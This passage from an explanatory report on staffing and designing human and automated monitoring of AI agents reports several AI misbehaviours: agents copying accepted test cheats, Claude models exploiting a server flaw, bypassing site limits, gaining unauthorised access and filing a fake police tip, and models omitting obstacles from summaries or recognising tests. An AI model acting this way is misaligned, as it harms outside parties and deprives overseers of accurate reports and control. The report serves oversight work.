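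Drawing sessions at random from all groups solves this for an estimate of last month's error rate, but not for a forecast. If a bad shortcut happened to start in two of the agency's groups last month, it could start in five next month, and reviewers can't learn how likely that is by reading more of last month's sessions. The estimate can also go out of date while reviewers are still working. A sample from the first round of Vaid's networks would have given a cheating rate of about 11%, but three rounds later the rate was 30%.

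So when a reviewer finds an error of this kind, the monitor should immediately check the agents that could have read the faulty work. The monitor should treat these extra cases as leads and keep them out of the random sample. The check is possible only if the logs record what each agent read as well as what it wrote.

An error can spread to other agents even after it is caught, if the bad example stays where they can find it. In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, and the record labelled nearly all of them as rejected. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. Vaid did not test whether deleting the cheats would have stopped the spread.

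Testing agents one at a time before release can't reveal any of this. In Vaid's first experiments, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted.

### How Anthropic found its agents' unintended actions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

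On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip with invented information about a homicide to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It had been making up example tasks and performing them on randomly chosen web pages. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

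Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them, because it had been marked as spam in the site's records and nobody had forwarded it. No complaint could have alerted the company sooner. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* explains that the model's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. A reviewer who checked the session only against those instructions could therefore have missed the problem. The standard for a wrong action has to cover harm to outsiders as well as disobedience.

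Anthropic found these cases in a later internal review, and it continues to scan stored transcripts for more. Its earlier search for more serious incidents shows how hard such a review is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January, in the missed set.

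This was a gap in the sampling frame, and reading the 141,000 transcripts more carefully would not have closed it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

With four incidents among 481 million transcripts, a random sample of 3,000 would have had about a 1 in 40,000 chance of including one. A monitor looking for very rare and serious actions has to search every transcript with an automated filter, and then needs to know what share of incidents the filter misses. Finding the four known incidents again is only weak evidence that the filter misses few. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew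 about them when it designed the wider search.

A modest random sample of the 472 million unflagged transcripts also could not rule out a large number of missed problems. If reviewers read 3,000 of them and found nothing, as many as 472,000 could still contain a problem. It would be more informative to add 100 invented incidents of different kinds to the transcripts and count how many the search flags.

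Some actions have to be stopped before they take effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic's newer blocking measures stopped every reported case when the company tested them. Anthropic already knew about these cases, so the test is weak evidence that the measures would stop new kinds of action. Anthropic has cut off live internet access in all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its measures work reliably.

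### What METR could and could not conclude

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which rely partly on its monitoring. In the August 2026 report, it argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning behaviour or goals that the developers did not intend, was low. Three METR staff, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They considered the report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

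An outsider who doesn't know what share of serious incidents monitoring catches can't tell whether a year without findings is good news. Suppose five serious incidents occur every year. Monitoring that catches 80% of such incidents would miss all five about once in 3,000 years, while monitoring that catches only 20% would miss all five in about one year out of three.

The METR reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the argument was coherent, but they couldn't draw a fresh sample of transcripts or measure a catch rate by reading a report. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but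 it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. An outside auditor of the benefits agency should likewise ask to choose sessions directly from the logs, since even an honest summary by the agency's own monitor can leave out important cases.

### What transcripts leave out

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the transcript may include it. Agents in Vaid's experiments often wrote that they copied a cheat because the team's record showed it as accepted. But Vaid puts more weight on the experiments that changed the label and counted what agents did, because written reasoning can omit the real causes of a model's behaviour. A monitor can likewise treat a stated reason as a hypothesis and test it with matched sessions that differ only in the suspected cause.

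Reviewers should treat an agent's closing summary with the same caution. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that its two new models were more likely than their predecessor to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. At the agency, a reviewer who read only the summaries might never learn that the agent had failed to open a payslip. The reviewer should compare the summary with the software's record of files opened, messages sent and figures entered.

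A harder problem arises if a system behaves differently when it is being observed, because sampling assumes that the sessions reviewers see are like the ones they don't. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. If an agent made errors in 1% of the sessions it recognised as tests and in 4% of its real work, reviewing 10,000 of those test sessions would give a very precise estimate of the 1% rate but miss the higher rate in real work.

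The agency should estimate the agent's error rate from real work, choosing sessions at random after they have ended so that the choice cannot affect what the agent did. This protects the estimate only for work that the logs record.

### The skills that agents add

Gaube and colleagues write that it is difficult to identify the abilities overseers need because AI systems are becoming more autonomous and complex. The incidents give some indication of what those abilities are.

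One skill needed to monitor AI agents is reading code. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, a university's public analysis tool returned an error, and Claude exploited a flaw in a script on the university's server to run commands there and finish the calculations. A reviewer who checked only the calculations could have recorded a success. Reviewers also have to make fine distinctions when they judge code. Vaid classified code as cheating if it singled out particular test inputs, but as honest if it used a general formula that happened to fit the visible tests.

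The reviewer also has to trace a long transcript back to the first step that went wrong. In Ameur and colleagues' example, AI judges recognised far fewer successes among the longest runs than among the shortest, so they can't simply take over this work. People may also do worse on long sessions, so the agency should measure catch rates separately for short and long ones.

Monitors need to know which tools and permissions an agent actually has. In the four cybersecurity incidents, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the real internet. A reviewer who trusted that description would have mistaken attacks on real systems for an exercise. In another case, a research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. At the agency, the monitor should keep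 a list of every register the agent can read, every record it can change and everyone it can write to, and have a technician test that list against the live system.

Finally, someone has to check the AI judges that scan the transcripts. Vaid used a program to flag possible cheating, then had language models that weren't told the experimental condition examine every flagged submission and a random 10% of the others. Only 78% of the flags were correct in the first experiment, but after Vaid revised the program, at least 99.4% were correct in the next six. A monitor who copied this design would still need people to judge a random sample of the language models' answers.

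With enough transcripts, even an excellent judge creates a lot of human work. If a judge wrongly flagged 0.1% of 9.2 million transcripts, people would have 9,200 false alarms to read. At 20 minutes each, reading them would take about 3,100 hours.

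## Whom to hire and how many

Hardly anyone can interpret benefit law, design a stratified sample, extract a log, trace a fault through software and also order a shutdown. An organisation therefore has to decide which of these abilities every reviewer needs and which it can leave to one specialist.

| Skill | Who needs it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | Every reviewer | Reviewers pass wrong decisions that look plausible |
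| Sampling and estimation | One specialist, while reviewers learn the basics | The team reports a precise but wrong error rate |
| Data handling | One specialist, perhaps from the IT department | The sample leaves out cases that never reached the log |
| System knowledge | One person who hears of every update | Nobody connects a rise in errors with its cause |
| Investigation | One or two people | The team finds the same fault every month and can't explain it |
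| Authority to stop the system | One named manager and a deputy | Everyone knows about a serious fault and the system keeps running |

Every reviewer needs subject knowledge, not just a specialist, because each judges cases alone. If a reviewer at the benefits agency believes that a lump sum in arrears counts as monthly income, the statistician will receive wrong labels. Reviewers need only a little sampling knowledge, but without it someone might swap a difficult file for an easier one and bias the estimate without knowing it.

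One sampling specialist can serve a large team because sampling work hardly grows with the number of reviews. A plan for 3,000 cases takes about as long to write as one for 300.

To intervene, an overseer needs formal permission to stop the system, but also expertise, willingness to act and a correct understanding of the situation, according to Gaube and colleagues. The manager with this authority should be able to read a control chart and know what would replace the system while it is off.

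### A single generalist or a team

A small office doesn't have enough review work to justify a team. If it has 1,000 decisions a year, it needs to review 314 of them to estimate an error rate of about 5% to within two percentage points. At half an hour each, with a fifth of the cases reviewed twice, that takes 188 hours a year, or less than two months of one person's review time.

One person shouldn't do all the monitoring, because a lone monitor can't measure how often reviewers disagree and can't be tested with errors he or she planted. The smallest sensible arrangement is probably two part-time reviewers who know the subject and a consultant who approves the sampling plan.

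Larger organisations need a wider mix of people. Gaube and colleagues tried out a template for documenting oversight in hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They found that detailed answers required people who work with the system, technical experts, and experts in governance and ethics.

In a team, each member may assume that another is dealing with a problem, as in the hiring example with two overseers. A written list can prevent much of this by naming one person for each task, such as drawing the sample, settling disputed cases and responding to an alarm. Members also need to know enough about each other's work to recognise when to ask for help.

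### Subject experts or oversight specialists

An organisation can recruit reviewers who know the subject, such as experienced caseworkers, or people trained to detect failures in AI systems. Some evidence supports preferring subject experts.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect that passed the checks provided. Beginners found and fixed 17% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

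The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill. It also tested people on checking single outputs rather than monitoring many. But it gives an employer little reason to choose a frequent user of AI over someone who knows the work.

Subject experts don't necessarily know how to oversee an AI system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops in which experts in psychology or computer science checked an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

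Participants' preferred approaches included concentrating on borderline grades, on the AI's known weaknesses, or on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Concentrating on the easy, enjoyable tests can't show how well the system grades the others. These experts needed someone to draw a random sample for them.

Reviewing also seems to be teachable. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. More of them recognised the defects in the second round, though they didn't check more often. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the exercise. Still, an organisation can reasonably hire people for their subject knowledge, train them to review, and add a specialist in sampling.

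### Medicare's written requirement for a statistician

Medicare, whose auditors project overpayments from samples of claims, has had a written standard for sampling experts for more than two decades.

In *Use of Statistical Sampling for Overpayment Estimation* (2001), HCFA, the agency that then ran Medicare, required a statistician or someone with equivalent expertise to approve the sampling method in writing. HCFA wrote that the expert "should possess a master's degree in statistics or have equivalent experience", and attached a list of textbooks to show the minimum level of understanding.

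CMS, its successor, replaced this wording with more specific criteria that took effect in January 2019. An expert now has to meet one of four combinations of education and experience.

| Education | Experience of applying sampling methods and interpreting results |
|---|---|
| Significant coursework in probability and estimation, without a required degree | 10 years |
| Bachelor's degree in statistics or a related field | 6 years |
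| Master's degree | 4 years |
| Doctorate | 1 year |

The degree routes also require significant coursework in probability and estimation. CMS didn't list this requirement among the sections changed in its 2023 revision or in a later one, so the 2019 wording still appears to be in force. A new graduate with a master's degree could have met the 2001 standard but would now need four more years of practice, while someone without a degree now has an explicit way to qualify.

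The statistician may be an employee or a consultant, but the contractor has to find one before it starts sampling. The statistician approves the method, then reviews the results before the contractor demands payment. CMS also tells contractors to verify that their medical review unit agrees with the statistical findings, so a contractor can't issue a figure without both the statistician's review and the medical reviewers' agreement.

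The requirement ensures that a named person with relevant experience has to defend the method, though complaints from providers' statisticians suggest that it doesn't guarantee good work.

The benefits agency could copy most of this. It should require a signature when it adopts a sampling plan and whenever it changes the design, the weights or the correction for an AI judge. It would need to add some skills to Medicare's list, because someone can spend ten years estimating overpayments without using a control chart or measuring a language model's sensitivity.

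### What went wrong in New York

New York City shows what can happen when consulting an expert is optional. Its Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent auditor test any automated hiring tools they use for bias every year, and to publish a summary. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called that enforcement ineffective. The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 in the same material, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

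The auditors counted potential violations, and one company could have several, so the count doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The difference is still too large to be explained by a few borderline judgments.

A lack of expertise seems to only partly explain the poor reviews. According to DLA Piper, the auditors attributed them to staff not following proper procedures. Staff had not used the department's formal "Enforcement Workbook" or consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, whose employees could have helped.

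The problems required different skills. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. A clerk with a checklist can see whether a company has posted a summary, but judging the data and methods takes statistical knowledge. The department would have needed both the workbook and the specialists, and hiring a statistician would have changed little unless staff consulted them.

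The sampling frame also excluded any company that ignored the law and published no bias audit. The 32 companies came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified employers with published audits.

Complaints were unlikely to fill this gap, because three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

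The department blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to consult the technology office. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations, so better reviewers will still see only the cases that people report.

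### Calculating the number of reviewers

The number of reviewers needed depends on the sample size and how long each review takes. In an invented example, an insurer uses an AI system to decide claims and wants to review 3,000 decisions a month. The table compares the insurer with the benefits agency, which reviews 400 decisions a week.

| | Insurer | Benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews per month | 3,000 | 1,733 |
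| Minutes per review | 12 | 30 |
| Hours for first reviews | 600 | 867 |
| Hours for reviewing 20% a second time | 120 | 173 |
| Total hours | 720 | 1,040 |
| Reviewers, at 100 review hours each | 7.2, so 8 | 10.4, so 11 |

A full-time employee works roughly 150 hours a month, but leave, training, meetings and breaks take up part of that. If the insurer assumed that each reviewer would spend all 150 hours reviewing, it would hire only five reviewers and its backlog would grow.

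The time per review is the easiest figure to get wrong. If the insurer's reviews took 18 minutes instead of 12, it would need 11 reviewers instead of eight. Before hiring anyone, the insurer should time a few dozen randomly chosen reviews, including the long ones.

Eight reviewers give the insurer 800 hours, which leaves some room for other work. If two reviewers disagree about 5% of the 600 cases they both judge, an adjudicator has 30 disputes to settle, which takes 15 hours at half an hour each. Adding 62 seeded errors to measure the team's catch rate would take another 12 hours.

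If one reviewer is absent for a month, the team has 700 hours and can't finish about 80 of the reviews. It should choose at random which cases to drop. Otherwise, reviewers who run out of time will tend to skip the longest files, and the error rate will describe only the shorter ones.

The eight reviewers don't include any specialists. If the insurer can afford only eight people, it should probably replace two of the reviewers with a sampling specialist and an investigator. The remaining six could review 2,500 decisions a month. At an error rate of 2%, the margin of error would grow only from 0.50 to 0.55 percentage points. The chance that the sample includes at least one case of a fault affecting 1 decision in 1,000 would fall from 95% to 92%.

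This comparison assumes that specialists earn the same as reviewers, which they probably don't. Even if the two specialists cost as much as four reviewers, the four remaining reviewers could do about 1,670 reviews, with a margin of 0.67 points. That loss of precision is modest compared with the errors that a poor sampling frame or unweighted results can cause.

### A practical selection test

An employer can learn more by giving candidates a sample of the work than by asking how careful they are, which is unlikely to help. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they had failed to fix the hidden defect.

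The main exercise for candidates who will review decisions is a batch of cases with planted errors. The benefits agency could use 40 short cases, 15 of them wrong, and allow five minutes for each. To pass, a candidate would have to identify at least ten of the 15 wrong cases and mark no more than three of the 25 correct ones as wrong.

Someone who catches 80% of errors and wrongly marks 3% of correct decisions would pass this test about 93% of the time. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI judge of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. That gives a d′ of about 1.1, compared with 2.7 for the agency's hypothetical reviewers. Someone with the experts' rates would pass the agency's test 5% of the time.

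The test is much worse at separating candidates of middling ability. Someone who catches 60% of errors has about a 40% chance of finding at least ten, so the agency shouldn't rank people by small differences in their scores. It should also have its current reviewers take the test first. If half of them fail, either the pass mark is too high or the current reviewers miss too many errors, which is a more urgent problem than recruitment.

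After a practice round, all candidates should get the same cases. Otherwise, their scores would depend partly on who happened to get easier ones. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the share of participants who fixed a defect ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest.

The seeded errors should include omissions, such as a decision made without a second payslip that the system should have requested. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading AI models and two commercial review tools. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were passages deleted from the papers. The study tested AI reviewers rather than people, but candidates will probably have AI tools at work, so an employer should want to know what the candidates can add.

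Candidates should also write down how they checked each case and what the right decision would be. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants made 71 usable attempts at tasks with hidden defects. They did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of these attempts, but examined a risk specific to the task in only 40 and fixed the defect in 28.

One of those tasks involved a billing program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the fault, because the balance should be zero, while rerunning the supplied example might not. An employer can look for candidates who work out what could be wrong and then choose a check that would reveal it.

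Employers should give candidates for the sampling post a flawed sampling plan to review. For example, the plan might be described as covering all applications but draw only from the log of completed decisions. It might also have reviewers replace any missing file with another and leave "error" undefined. A good candidate will find these flaws and explain whether each could make the estimated error rate too high or too low.

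An exercise for testing candidates for an investigator role could use a table of 2,000 reviewed decisions in which errors are concentrated in a hidden group, such as self-employed people who applied on paper. The table should also include a decoy, such as a small office with two chance errors in 15 decisions. To pass, the candidate has to find the combination of attributes that defines the hidden group and propose a fresh sample to confirm it, without reporting that the small office is failing.

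The agency should then compare test scores with how many seeded errors each new reviewer catches on the job. With eight reviewers, even a correlation of 0.6 could easily be due to chance, so employers would learn more by using the same test and pooling their results.

### What certification requires

A certificate may not be able to replace such a test. The international standard for AI auditors, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), sets requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems, meaning the policies and processes by which a company governs its AI. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) describes this as a new certification market.

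An auditor needs at least:

- education or training equivalent to university level;
- four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and one year related to AI systems;
- 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems;
- ten audit days or three audits of management systems within the last five years, with some of this experience under supervision.

Other knowledge can be spread across the team, including data quality, bias, risk assessment and software development. ISO/IEC acknowledge that one person may not have all the necessary skills. Until 2027, team leaders can count information security audits towards their required experience in place of audits of AI management systems.

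The competence requirements mention monitoring and measurement but not sampling or estimating error rates, so someone could meet them all without ever having calculated a confidence interval. Medicare's standard calls for years of experience in sampling, whereas the ISO/IEC standard calls for years in information technology.

This is reasonable for the job the standard covers. An auditor of a management system checks whether the benefits agency has a procedure for monitoring errors, not how many errors there are. ISO/IEC also require the certificate to state that it doesn't authorise the labelling of products. A certified agency's system could still get 5% of decisions wrong.

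Such experience is therefore useful evidence when hiring for a compliance post but weak evidence when hiring for a sampling post. There is no settled minimum level of expertise for overseers in general. The review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) lists as an open question how familiar people must be with language models to oversee them meaningfully. It recommends training with measurable results.

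### Independence, pay and careers

The ISO/IEC standard is more directly useful on independence. A certifier may not advise its clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even if it calls them "inspections". If a client withholds records that the certifier needs, the audit can't take place until the client grants access.

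An agency's own monitors can't be independent in this sense, because the agency employs them. But the agency can separate the roles that conflict most. Caseworkers shouldn't review decisions they approved, and the people who built or bought the system shouldn't choose the sample. The monitoring team should report to someone who isn't judged on processing speed or a low error rate. The American food-stamp reviews showed the risk of giving reviewers' employers bonuses for finding few errors. If another department withholds files, the monitors should say they can't give an estimate, instead of calculating one from the files they did receive.

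Stopping the system creates a harder conflict. A monitor who has to answer for the resulting backlog may hesitate to stop it, and an operations manager may always find a reason to keep it running. One solution is to let the monitoring team order a short suspension when errors exceed an agreed threshold. The operations manager would have to give written reasons for restarting the system.

Pay can distort the reviews as well. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Part of the extra time went into repairing the code, but a six-minute target would have discouraged the people who investigated. A bonus for each error found would instead reward reviewers for marking doubtful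 cases as wrong. A fixed salary avoids both incentives.

That salary should at least match an experienced caseworker's, or the people with the best subject knowledge will have little reason to apply. They also need a reason to stay. Participants in Faas and colleagues' study wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful contribution and contact with other overseers. A weekly meeting about disputed cases would meet some of these needs and make the reviewers' standard more consistent.

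An agency could promote reviewers to adjudicating disputes, and then to investigation or sampling. Employers can recognise experience in sampling, as Medicare does for people without a degree, but Medicare's route takes ten years. An agency that wants to train its own specialist has to start well before the current one leaves.

### Keeping people in practice

The best reviewers at the benefits agency are people who spent years deciding cases from the full file. If caseworkers now only approve the system's proposals, the agency may have nobody to replace those reviewers when they retire. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar argument in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". As Dissanayake and colleagues summarise it, automation turns people into supervisors while taking away the experience they need when it fails.

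The evidence for this in AI oversight is still indirect. One of the 12 people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said that their coding skills were getting rusty because AI generated everything. In the experiment, better programmers caught more defects, which suggests that losing programming skill would weaken oversight. But the experiment compared different people at one time and didn't follow anyone whose skill declined.

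Gaube and colleagues propose training as a remedy. Courses can teach the rules but may not give people enough experience with difficult cases. The agency could also have caseworkers decide some real cases without seeing the system's answer, and use those decisions in its monitoring.

Suppose each of the fifty caseworkers spends two hours a week on this. At half an hour a case, they would decide 200 cases, half of the agency's weekly random sample. This would take about 6% of their working time, and the number of dedicated reviewers could fall from 11 to about six. Experts would still have to check a random part of the caseworkers' answers, because people who are out of practice will make more mistakes.

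Alternatively, the agency could rotate caseworkers through the review team for three months at a time. If eight of its 11 reviewer posts were rotated, each caseworker would return about every 19 months. Caseworkers would get longer periods of practice, but the agency would have to train eight new or returning reviewers every quarter. The other three posts would need to be permanent, so that the standard for calling a decision wrong didn't change with the staff.
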